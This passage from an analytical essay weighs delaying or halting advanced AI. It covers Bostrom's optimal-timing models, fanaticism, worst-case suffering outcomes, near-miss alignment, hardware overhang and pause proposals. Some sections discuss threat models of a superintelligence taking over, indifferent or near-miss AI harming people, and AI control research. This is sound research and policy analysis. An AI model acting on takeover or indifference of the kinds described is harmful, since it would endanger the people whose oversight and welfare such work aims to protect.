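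Waiting also leaves other dangers in place. The 2009 online post *Why safety is not safe* made this point against people who regard stopping a technology as the safe choice. A civilization without advanced AI can still have a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a Friendly AI might help prevent them. If these dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction per year in the example, they would take about three centuries to cancel the delay's 15-point gain. At 1% per year, they would take about 30 years. So other dangers are a strong reason to hurry only for someone who thinks they are very large or is considering a very long halt.

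Binder (2021) studied this trade-off more formally in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a person can. In the model, it is best to delay launch as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers it. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be rational to accept. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk.

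### Bostrom's two papers

Bostrom has written the best-known case for patience and one of the best-known cases for hurrying. The case for patience, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), argues that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, even though each second of delay in colonizing space loses potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If a future of a billion years is at stake, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years of delay.

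Bostrom's calculation justifies any delay anybody has proposed, even without the risk of a worst outcome, because it counts both extinction and a permanently ruined future as the loss of almost everything. But it depends on the future being very long. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* sets out the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that reducing today's risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if risk soon falls below 1% per century and stays there. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. If risk stayed at 10% per century, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years rather than ten million.

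*Astronomical Waste* also considers person-affecting views, on which the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom wrote that someone with such a view must weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper quantifies this tradeoff.

The later paper compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but so will the disease. Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability $x$ of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

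$$(1-x)\times1400>40,$$

that is, when $x$ is below about 97%. The limit rises to 98.6% if life afterwards is twice as good, and falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. The 97% is the break-even point for average life expectancy, rather than a level of risk anyone must accept. Because the calculation uses averages, it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. Bostrom introduces the more complicated models partly because people don't judge such risks by the average outcome. Most people, for example, would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them.

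He then allows for waiting. Before launch, everyone has a constant yearly chance of dying, $m_0=1/40$, and after a successful launch it drops to $m_1=1/1400$. The risk that launching kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at rate $r$ as safety research advances. Expected remaining years of life for a launch at time $t$ are

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

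The first term counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best waiting time is the $t$ that makes $E(t)$ largest. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
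|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research is fast enough to help substantially but too slow to finish early. Caring less about the distant future can make the best wait much longer. When the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year raises the best wait from nothing to 29 years. Another version of the model assumes that life after launch is twice as good and allows for risk aversion. In that version, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch still has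 a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom also considers *when* to wait. He supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI were ready today with a risk of either 20% or 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two periods of faster progress. If AGI were ten years away but people could somehow have it now, they should take it now and then pause for the same 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates are assumptions, and the recommended timing would change under a different assumption about when safety research is most productive.

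### What the 2026 model leaves out

The worst outcome in Bostrom's model is that everyone dies. The model counts this failure as zero years of life, and no outcome counts as less than zero. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including digital minds with moral status, so the model does not account for an AI that runs vast numbers of suffering digital workers.

It's easy to add the case in which an AI keeps people alive in misery. Suppose this happens with probability $s$, lasts as long as the good life would have lasted, and is $k$ times as bad as that life is good. Launching then beats never launching when

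$$(1-x-s)\times1400-sk\times1400>40.$$

With $s$ at 1% and no risk of extinction, launching is the better option only if $k$ is below about 96. So even for somebody who cares only about people now alive, a 1% chance of a worst outcome can reverse the model's result if that outcome is bad enough.

The model's constant death rate of one in 40 a year, or 2.5%, is too high for short delays. The current rate is about 0.76%, or 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people, because most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. The model therefore makes short delays look more than three times as deadly as they would be. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using 0.76% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The best wait would actually be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age.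 With an initial risk of 5%, launching immediately is still best under the formula.

Most critics have instead challenged the moral assumptions. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another argued that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. If only the living matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, of course they should gamble almost everything on AI. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality.

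Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as a possible component of a more plausible view, not as his whole ethics, and that it's worth working out what each component implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people centuries away. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone now alive has a good life. The critic is right, so the model alone isn't enough to decide policy. But the deaths it counts are real, and any view that gives living people some weight has to include them.

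In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model implies that older people should want an earlier launch, other things equal, but Bostrom adds that they may have different beliefs about the risk or care about their grandchildren.

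### How much risk reduction must a year buy?

Bostrom's equation also gives a rule for when to stop waiting. If $p$ is the current risk, another year pays for itself, in life-years for people now alive, as long as

$$rp>m_0(1-p)-m_1.$$

The left-hand side is how far the risk falls in a year. The right-hand side is the yearly death rate times the chance that a launch would have gone well, minus a small allowance for the years people enjoy while they wait. At a risk of 20%, the risk must fall by 1.9 percentage points a year with Bostrom's death rate, and by about half a point with the actual death rate. At low risk, the figure with the actual death rate is a little under 0.7 points, which people who debate the question usually round to 1% per year.

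Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, has defended roughly this standard in online debates. In one of his examples, AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a ten-year pause halves it. If 68 million people die each year and AI could have saved them, 680 million people, or 8.3% of everyone alive, would die because of the pause. The pause would lower each person's risk of dying from AI by one percentage point. Even a two-year pause with the same benefit would not meet the standard.

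One critic accepted the arithmetic that, if future people count for nothing, a pause isn't worthwhile when it reduces the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a considerably larger reduction. Another thought that a well-timed five-year slowdown could halve the risk. With Barnett's 2% risk, that would be a reduction of only 0.2 points a year, far below the threshold. With a 20% risk, it would be two points a year, well above it. So people can agree on the proportion by which a pause would reduce the risk and still disagree about whether to have one, because they start from different estimates of the risk. Barnett also disagrees about the proportion, since he doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount.

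The critics also rejected 1% as the right standard. The one who favoured a five-year slowdown would accept a year's delay to reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, allowing for wars and other upheavals in the meantime. If the deaths were the only harm from delay, a reduction of 0.002 points would be enough, because this critic cares mostly about the long-term future. A third participant guessed that no government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year earlier, and that society would accept a risk nearer 0.01%.

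Barnett thought common sense was closer to 1%. He argued that most people care far more about the living than about the species, citing how much they spend on health care compared with preventing extinction, as well as public debt and falling birth rates. The reply was that people also spend little on fighting ageing, and care more about children growing up than about the old living longer. None of this is good evidence of an exchange rate, since nobody has offered the public this trade. The disputed standards range from 0.002 to 1 percentage point per year of delay, so one person might demand 500 times as much from a pause as another.

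Delay is even easier to justify if it reduces the risk of an outcome worse than extinction. For someone who thinks such an outcome is a hundred times as bad as everyone's death, a year of delay needs to reduce its risk by only 0.01 percentage points, compared with one point for the risk of extinction. Barnett grants that a utilitarian could coherently argue for delay on the grounds that misaligned AI would lead to immense suffering. But he objects that the usual case for a pause instead assumes, without argument, that human lives are worth more than AI lives.

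Barnett develops the thought in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where he finds that a significant delay is clearly beneficial on only one of three moral views he considers. Total utilitarianism isn't that view, because it would also value an AI civilization that replaced humanity if its members were conscious. Suppose that, in the worked example, such a civilization always followed human extinction and was worth the full +100. Building now would then score 89 and delaying 94.5. The advantage of delay would shrink from 15 points to 5.5, and those 5.5 points would come entirely from the lower risk of a worst outcome. Someone who shares Barnett's impartiality but takes worst outcomes seriously would still have a reason to wait, though a weaker one.

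### Can a tiny probability decide the matter?

A 1% or 0.5% chance isn't tiny. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. But suppose the probability of a worst outcome is one in a trillion. Anyone can offset that low probability in an expected-value calculation by assuming the outcome is bad enough. At a value of $-10^{18}$, it subtracts a million points from the expected value, and nothing else in the table matters. Fanaticism is the view that this reasoning is correct, and that a tiny probability of a sufficiently extreme outcome can outweigh everything else.

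Yudkowsky named the standard objection Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the universe to create and kill an unimaginable number of people. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a larger number, and at some point the expected loss from refusing seems to exceed five dollars. Most people conclude that the calculation is flawed, though they disagree about where.

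The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). For any chance of winning a prize, a slightly smaller chance of a vastly better prize seems at least as good. Repeating this step enough times leads to the fanatical conclusion that a minute chance of something enormous is better than a sure benefit. Avoiding that conclusion requires either refusing one of the trades, however much better the next prize is, or denying that the rankings carry over from one step to the next. Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism can make the right choice today depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. His argument concerns good outcomes, but the same steps work for bad ones. A slightly smaller chance of a vastly worse outcome seems at least as bad, so repeating the step ranks a minute chance of universal torment as worse than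 a certain but lesser harm.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of weighing small chances of huge payoffs has an unattractive implication. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for a hundred years with a probability of $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 swaps the ticket is good for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, but the chance that it works is about two in $10^{22}$, and the person dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that the person should accept every swap. They call it timid if it implies that the person should at some point reject a tiny increase in risk, however large the prize. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B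 is better than C, then A is better than C.

Bounded value, a timid theory, limits how bad (or good) an outcome can be for purposes of decision, so making a disaster bigger eventually adds almost nothing. A mugger then can't win by naming larger numbers. If the lower limit, or floor, is −1,000, the worst outcome in the example can never reach −10,000, and the delay always beats the halt. But somebody has to choose the floor, and there is no obvious reason to put it at −1,000 rather than −100,000. Doubling the number of victims also hardly matters once an outcome is close to the floor, which is hard to accept for anyone whose main concern is suffering.

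Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in ten thousand as zero. But whether a risk is ignored then depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A sign error, a sadistic ruler and a carried-out threat might each fall below the limit while their combined probability is well above it.

### Extreme good outcomes

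A tiny chance of an extremely good outcome can change an expected-value ranking as much as a tiny chance of an extremely bad one. Suppose that building AI, now or later, has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leading to a future worth +10 million, and that the probability of extinction is lower by the same amount. This adds 1,000 points to both building now and building after a delay. Even with the worst outcome at −10,000, building now scores 950, the delay 1,010 and the lasting halt 20. An outcome nobody expects has moved the halt from first place to last. A supporter of the halt can then propose a one-in-a-million chance of something worth −1 billion, which subtracts 1,000 points from both building options and restores the old ranking.

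Bostrom relied on a remote good outcome in *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that people should assign at least about a 1% chance that someone now alive will live to enjoy a cosmic civilization, and that they might gain billions of subjective years of life. He allowed that this might be "a long shot", but it could still outweigh nearer concerns for someone who maximizes expected value, and on a person-affecting view it's a reason for speed. He later wrote a version of Pascal's mugging in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous amount of happy life instead of threatening anyone.

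Someone with a strict suffering-focused view can reject the symmetry by denying that any amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. That removes the +10 million from the calculation and leaves the −1 billion. But this person then has to rank every option by tiny differences in the probability of the very worst outcomes. A halt could also lead to those outcomes if it broke down or left AI to a crueller government, and nobody can estimate the chance of that precisely enough to tell two in a million from three in a million.

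Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* describes a related way of answering critics, which it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". Somebody makes a strong claim about the future and, when a critic finds the evidence thin, falls back on saying that its probability is at least not trivial. This wouldn't matter much if the stakes were ordinary, but when they are astronomical, even the weaker claim is enough to produce the same practical conclusion. People who appeal to worst outcomes can avoid the charge by giving a reason for their probability figure, which is easier for suffering as a by-product than for a sign error.

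### Precautionary rules

Some philosophers would decide without using probabilities. The simplest way is to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends maximin only under three conditions taken from John Rawls. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable results under the alternatives. Gardiner also limits the rule to realistic threats, which excludes cases such as a mugger who claims to have magic powers.

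In the example, maximin favours the lasting halt whether a worst outcome is worth −1,000 or −10,000, because only the halt excludes it. Two of the conditions for using maximin are met, since nobody has reliable probabilities and a worst outcome is plainly unacceptable. The condition that people care little about further gains is doubtful. A healthy person content with the world as it is might not care much about what superintelligence could add, but for a 70-year-old with cancer it might be the only chance of living another ten years.

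Maximin also can't rank the options if the halt could fail. If there is a realistic chance that somebody breaks the halt and secretly builds a badly designed AI, all three options have the same worst possible result, and choosing between them requires probabilities again.

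## Would slowing AI make the worst outcomes less likely or more likely?

Slowing AI could lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of something worse. Suppose a superintelligence can turn out in three ways. It may be indifferent to people, in which case everyone dies. It may be nearly aligned, with goals that match the intended ones except for some error. Or it may do what a person or group of people wants. The table below uses invented numbers for all three cases. An indifferent AI has a 1% chance of leading to a worst outcome (through suffering workers, for example). A nearly aligned AI has a 10% chance, because its error may make it a near miss. A human-controlled AI has a 1% chance, because its controllers may be cruel or careless.

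| Option | Indifferent AI | Nearly aligned AI | Human-controlled AI | Total risk of a worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.45% |
| Delay that half solves alignment | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.90% |
| Delay that almost solves alignment | 20% | 2% | 78% | 1.18% |
| Delay that half solves alignment and improves institutions | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.42% |

In the last row, better laws and leaders cut the risk from a human-controlled AI to 0.2%. Every delay in the table makes extinction less likely, but a delay that only half solves alignment makes a worst outcome more likely. If a worst outcome is more than about 44 times as bad as extinction, that increase outweighs the 20-point fall in the risk of extinction.

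Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, thinks it's unclear whether s-risks are greater if humans keep control of AI or if they lose it, although debates about a pause usually treat human control as success. People have a long record of moral failings, and competition can cause suffering whoever is in charge. He cites Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would cause less suffering, in expectation, than uncontrolled AGI.

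The 52% measures how unsure Tomasik is about whether AI-controlled or human-controlled futures would be worse. It doesn't show that they are about equally bad, because one could be far worse than the other without anybody knowing which. But Vinding concludes that preventing horrific AI-controlled futures is about as urgent as preventing horrific human-controlled ones.

A participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion open to anyone in March 2025, challenged this conclusion, objecting that Vinding gives no reason for treating the two as equal. A superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity, so it could cause suffering on a much larger scale. This is a good argument for a halt, during which people would have no superintelligence. It's a weaker argument for a delay, because people would have one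 afterward, and Vinding is worried about what they would do with it.

Vinding thinks it is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, and that most advocates of a pause are overconfident, though he doesn't oppose campaigning for one. He also expects other work, such as research on preventing the worst AI failures in particular, to reduce more suffering for the same effort. That could be true even if a pause would help.

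### What people could do with the time

While a halt lasts, there is no superintelligence that could cause the worst outcomes. Apart from this delay, slowing AI helps only if people use the extra time to make those outcomes less likely.

People who want to slow AI usually hope that alignment research will catch up with AI capabilities. Some kinds of research would help much more than others to prevent the worst outcomes. Researchers could work out how to keep an AI's goals from containing a detailed description of what people dread, how AI systems could settle disputes without threats, and which programs are capable of suffering. Research that only makes AI systems more obedient would help less, since a cruel ruler would benefit from it too.

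OscarD, a participant in the symposium, found it surprisingly hard to think of important work that would reduce the risk of extinction without also improving the futures in which people survive. For example, a more cautious transition to superintelligence would leave more time for alignment work and also make human takeovers and suffering digital minds less likely. OscarD wondered whether this overlap was suspicious, and then found some differences. Research on controlling AI systems mostly helps prevent extinction, while work on the rights of digital minds mostly helps improve the futures in which people survive. A delay spent entirely on control research would therefore do little for the digital minds people might later create.

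Moral views may also change during a delay. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks some set of institutions or values is quite a bit more likely to become permanent this century than humanity is to go extinct. AI could make them permanent by enforcing a regime's rules indefinitely or keeping its rulers alive. If that happens, the values people hold at the time will matter enormously, and a delay would give those values more time to improve. OscarD expects, for instance, that once hardly anyone eats animals, people will stop making excuses for factory farming. But Tremlett wondered whether ideologies spread furthest when their followers seek converts and tolerate no rivals. If so, another fifty years could leave the world with worse values than it has now, which makes moral change only a weak reason for delay.

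The case for agreements between powers is stronger. Two governments that each expect the other to build a superintelligence first have little reason to hold back. With more time, they could agree to build one together or to forbid their systems from threatening beings that can suffer. Either agreement would make conflict between AI systems less likely. A supporter of a global moratorium argued in the symposium that a moratorium would reduce s-risks from superintelligence and preserve options for reducing s-risks caused by humans. For example, people could still decide not to take factory farming into space.

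### Slower growth and the race to Friendly AI

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gave a more specific reason to expect delay to help. Yudkowsky saw the future as a race between Friendly AI (FAI) and Unfriendly AI. He thought that Friendly AI needed a chain of mathematical insights, each building on the last, so adding researchers would speed it up only a little. Developers of Unfriendly AI could more easily divide the work, patch the pieces together and make up for missing insights with computing power. Faster economic growth adds researchers and computers everywhere, which helps Unfriendly AI more.

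Suppose Unfriendly AI takes 200,000 researcher-years of work that can be divided among any number of people, while Friendly AI takes 30 one-year steps that must be done in order. If 10,000 researchers work on ordinary AI, Unfriendly AI arrives after 20 years, before Friendly AI is finished. If only 5,000 do, Unfriendly AI takes 40 years, while Friendly AI still takes 30 and arrives a decade earlier.

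Yudkowsky wished for worlds in which Unfriendly AI would arrive by default in 2055 instead of 2035. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid chances to help the economy grow. He wasn't proposing that anyone sabotage the economy, since he thought such efforts would have very small effects and many would be risky.

One commenter pointed out that a slowdown that affects everyone equally only postpones the result. If each of the 30 steps takes two years in the poorer world, Friendly AI takes 60 years and again comes too late. Others thought that peer review and similar institutions already let mathematicians divide up work that looks sequential. Others thought that a stagnant society would become more bitter and less willing to listen to cautious people.

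Paul Christiano made the most detailed objection. He thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on a long list of claims that had less than a 1% chance of all being true. Even if they were all true, he guessed, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse, or 0.00002% after allowing for the 1% chance. He expected growth to do far more good by reducing the total risk of war. Growth, he argued, speeds up what people are trying to do, such as science, education and better government, more than it speeds up accidents, conflicts and natural disasters, so a richer world suffers fewer disasters before it reaches any given level of technology.

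Yudkowsky replied that any event can be made to look improbable by breaking it into enough steps, even one that has already happened, such as the moon landing. He put odds of at least 5 to 1 on AI goals determining the long-run future, and of 2 to 1 to 4 to 1 on Friendly AI needing more sequential work. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of about 56% to 73% that both are true, where the top figure uses the 10 to 1 he also mentioned for the first. He also asked for a concrete story in which growth makes a sudden AI takeover go better. Christiano didn't have one, but still expected better education and public discussion to help people handle it. The debate made Yudkowsky question his conclusion, but he didn't give it up.

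Most of these objections are weaker against a delay that applies only to AI. Such a delay needn't make anybody poor or start a war, and it could slow AI development without slowing alignment research. The more serious problem is that much alignment research now consists of experiments on large AI models. Many teams can run these experiments at once, and a halt on training such models could stop some of them. Bostrom recommends a pause after AGI arrives because he assumes, contrary to Yudkowsky, that safety research goes fastest when researchers have the actual system to study.

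The 2013 argument also covers only who wins the race, not what happens if time runs out when the theory of Friendly AI is half finished and somebody uses it anyway.

### How a delay could backfire

For anyone concerned with worst outcomes, the first danger of slowing AI is that the delay might leave alignment half finished. Without a delay, developers might launch an AI that has goals unrelated to people and would kill everyone. With a few more years, researchers might learn to give an AI most human values but not how to check the result. The AI would then want a world full of people, or of minds like theirs, and any errors in its goals would shape how they lived. If only suffering counts, this near miss could be worse than extinction.

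This is an argument against a delay that is too short or is used for the wrong research. If near-miss risk is highest when alignment is partial, as Tomasik suggests, a longer delay could give researchers time to get beyond that stage. The argument also applies, with or without a delay, to any alignment research that brings AI goals closer to human values without guarding against errors. Present training methods may already carry some near-miss risk, so more research might reduce it.

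A delay could also increase the number of competitors. While the leading developers wait, others catch up on existing research and build data centres and power supplies. When the pause ends, several groups, instead of one or two, can train the most advanced systems. Several superintelligences with incompatible goals may exist at once, which makes extortion between them more likely.

At the symposium, the supporter of a moratorium said that if rivals kept catching up, it wouldn't really be a pause. A proper pause, they said, would include a worldwide taboo on AGI research, so that as few people worked on it as now work on eugenics, and those few would be easy to stop. The sceptic answered that groups could still build infrastructure and be ready when the pause ended. The supporter said it would end only when there was a global consensus to accept the remaining risk. The sceptic asked whether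 one country could opt out and others follow, and whether anyone could trust a global consensus to judge s-risks properly. The supporter thought enforcement could work as long as the superpowers took part. They conceded that people couldn't trust a global consensus to judge s-risks properly, but said it would still be far better than the present situation.

The supporter is right that a halt that stops everyone doesn't create new rivals. But the halt has to cover more than training, because a country that spends ten years building power stations and chip factories can start training quickly once the rules end. The sceptic's argument is strong against a pause that binds only the leaders in AI and expires on a known date.

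The size of the lead the winner needs also matters. Greg Colbourn, an invited guest, argued that the first superintelligence would take over even if its nearest rival were only hours behind, because it could do decades' worth of research in that time. Another participant doubted this. If Colbourn is right, the number of developers has little effect on the risk of conflict, since only one AI will ever have much power. The danger would then come from the goals of that AI or of whoever controls it.

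Another problem is unused computing power, often called a hardware overhang. Suppose a pause stops developers from training larger systems, but factories keep making chips and the available computing power doubles every year. If the pause ends after five years, a developer can use 32 times as much as before. AI then improves in one large jump instead of through a series of slightly better systems that engineers can test along the way.

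In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) says that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from this kind of jump. She thinks a pause that makes such jumps more likely would probably be bad overall, even if it helps alignment research. A jump would also give engineers fewer chances to catch bugs like OpenAI's reversed reward while systems are still easy to fix.

A halt that also limits chip production would leave less of a hardware overhang. One commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* imagined that Charles Babbage had built the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer he designed in the nineteenth century. Programming, and eventually work on Friendly AI, would have begun much earlier, while machines were still slow. The commenter argued that theory should run ahead of hardware, but a pause that stops research and not chip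 production would let hardware get ahead of theory.

Less careful developers could also take the lead. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay on pausing AI, describes how badly designed rules could cause this. If the rules have enough loopholes, compliance becomes effectively voluntary. People who worry about the risks then stop developing AI while others race ahead, and protective measures fall even further behind capabilities.

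The same thing can happen between countries. If a cautious country slows down alone, its nearest rival gets closer, so the cautious country has less time to pause for safety work late in development, when that work may be most useful. If the rival overtakes it by a wide margin, the rival has that time instead. Whether this makes a worst outcome more likely depends on how careful the rival is and how its rulers treat people they regard as enemies.

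Critics often object that rivals will never stop together, because each gains by racing no matter what the other does. *The Selfish Moratorium* points out that this assumes the benefits of supremacy exceed the harm of losing control of a superintelligence.

These four dangers can't simply be added together, because a near miss requires a delay that improves alignment, while a hardware overhang or a reckless leader makes alignment worse. A reckless developer who rushes out a huge, badly understood system will more likely kill people through the system's indifference. That system might still create workers that suffer, but it is unlikely to have human values with one sign reversed. Extortion that threatens human suffering also requires at least one AI that cares about people. So if delay would ruin alignment research, that is a good argument that delay makes extinction more likely, but a weaker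 argument that it makes a worst outcome more likely.

The effect of a halt on the worst outcomes also depends on the conditions for ending it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that more than 1,000 experts and public figures want a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and most of the public supports it. If "controllably" means only that an AI obeys its owners, the condition addresses uncontrolled AI but not owners who are cruel or indifferent to digital minds. A halt meant to prevent the worst outcomes would need further conditions, such as protections for any minds that can suffer and limits on what a single ruler can order.

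### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work is itself dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give her the chalk, and they argue that the same is true of AI safety measures.

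The argument has four premises.

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen. (A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, but they find it remarkably hard to answer. The argument doesn't apply to locks or sterile surgical instruments, because locking a door doesn't create more powerful burglars. And once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, chalk can't make the outcome any worse. The philosophers doubt that AI has any such limit,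 since it might torture people for eternity instead of killing them.

They give three reasons to doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can be. Second, each step closer to perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Third, even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would still sometimes get ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, one lapse means disaster, and the disaster is greater the later it comes.

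The argument doesn't need certain failure, but without it the numbers matter. Suppose that without a safety measure, a failure is certain and does damage $d$. With the measure, the probability of failure is $f$ and the damage is $D$. The measure is worthwhile when

$$fD<d.$$

The measure has to prevent more than 90% of failures if the later failure is ten times as bad, and more than 99.9% if it is a thousand times as bad. So the premises don't rule out safety work in general, but the share of failures it must prevent rises with the badness of the later failure. If $D$ is a worst outcome and its badness has no limit, no real measure can prevent enough failures, and the argument faces the problem of fanaticism.

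For worst outcomes, the second premise is doubtful. Killing people takes no precision, as Cappelen and colleagues say of damage in general, but keeping people alive in torment for eternity takes a good deal. More power makes extinction easier without necessarily giving an AI any reason to do something worse. The main exception is suffering as a by-product, because a more powerful AI can build more workers who might suffer. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues also describe a bullseye surrounded by hazards, where aiming for utopia and missing becomes increasingly dangerous. This is close to a near miss, and it is the case where their argument applies best to worst outcomes. Safety work that slightly improves an AI's aim might move its shot from a harmless part of the wall into the hazards.

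The argument's biggest weakness is its comparison of AI developers to a climber. A climber who falls is back on the ground, but AI developers who have an accident still have their chips, code and trained models, and can continue from where they were. Preventing an accident that kills 10,000 people would then save them without making the next accident worse.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. They answer that the later disasters may not be inevitable, since the destruction of the village might lead people to protect the town. They also suggest that seemingly safe AI will attract more funding and so become powerful sooner. Both are possible,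 but the argument now depends on a prediction that people will change course after a small disaster and won't without one, which doesn't follow from the premises about falling.

Some measures both let AI become more powerful and make its failures less harmful. The philosophers concede this with the example of handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she falls. Limits on what an AI system can access may work the same way, preventing some accidents and containing others.

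The climbing argument counts in favor of a permanent halt rather than against it, because a climber kept at four feet can't fall from a great height. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that their conclusion could support a ban on certain kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware. Sterri and Skjelbred compare a ban on research into powerful AI with ambitious safety technology, and they think reliable alignment and control would ultimately be much more desirable than a ban. But anyone who accepts the climbing argument believes that nobody can make alignment and control reliable enough, and so has to prefer the ban.

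A delay differs from a permanent halt because development later resumes. If nothing else changes in the meantime, the first failure comes later but at the same level of AI capability, so by this reasoning the delay neither helps nor harms. If chips have piled up, development resumes at a higher level of capability. If researchers have spent the time improving alignment, the same reasoning implies that the first failure will come when AI is more capable, which counts against the most common reason for wanting a delay. Someone who rejects that implication can still want a delay for that reason, but needs grounds for thinking that the extra research will prevent failures and not just postpone them.

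## Which policies of slowing or halting have been proposed, and what force do they rely on?

The proposals range from companies slowing down voluntarily to governments bombing data centres. Most cite extinction or loss of human control over AI as the reason, and hardly any mention outcomes worse than extinction. Anyone who wants to stop AI to prevent such outcomes therefore has to work with policies designed for a different danger.

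### Voluntary pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, said that a worldwide slowdown in the most advanced AI would "likely be a good thing". The Journal's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* reports that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow down or temporarily pause, to give alignment research and society more time. But Anthropic warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

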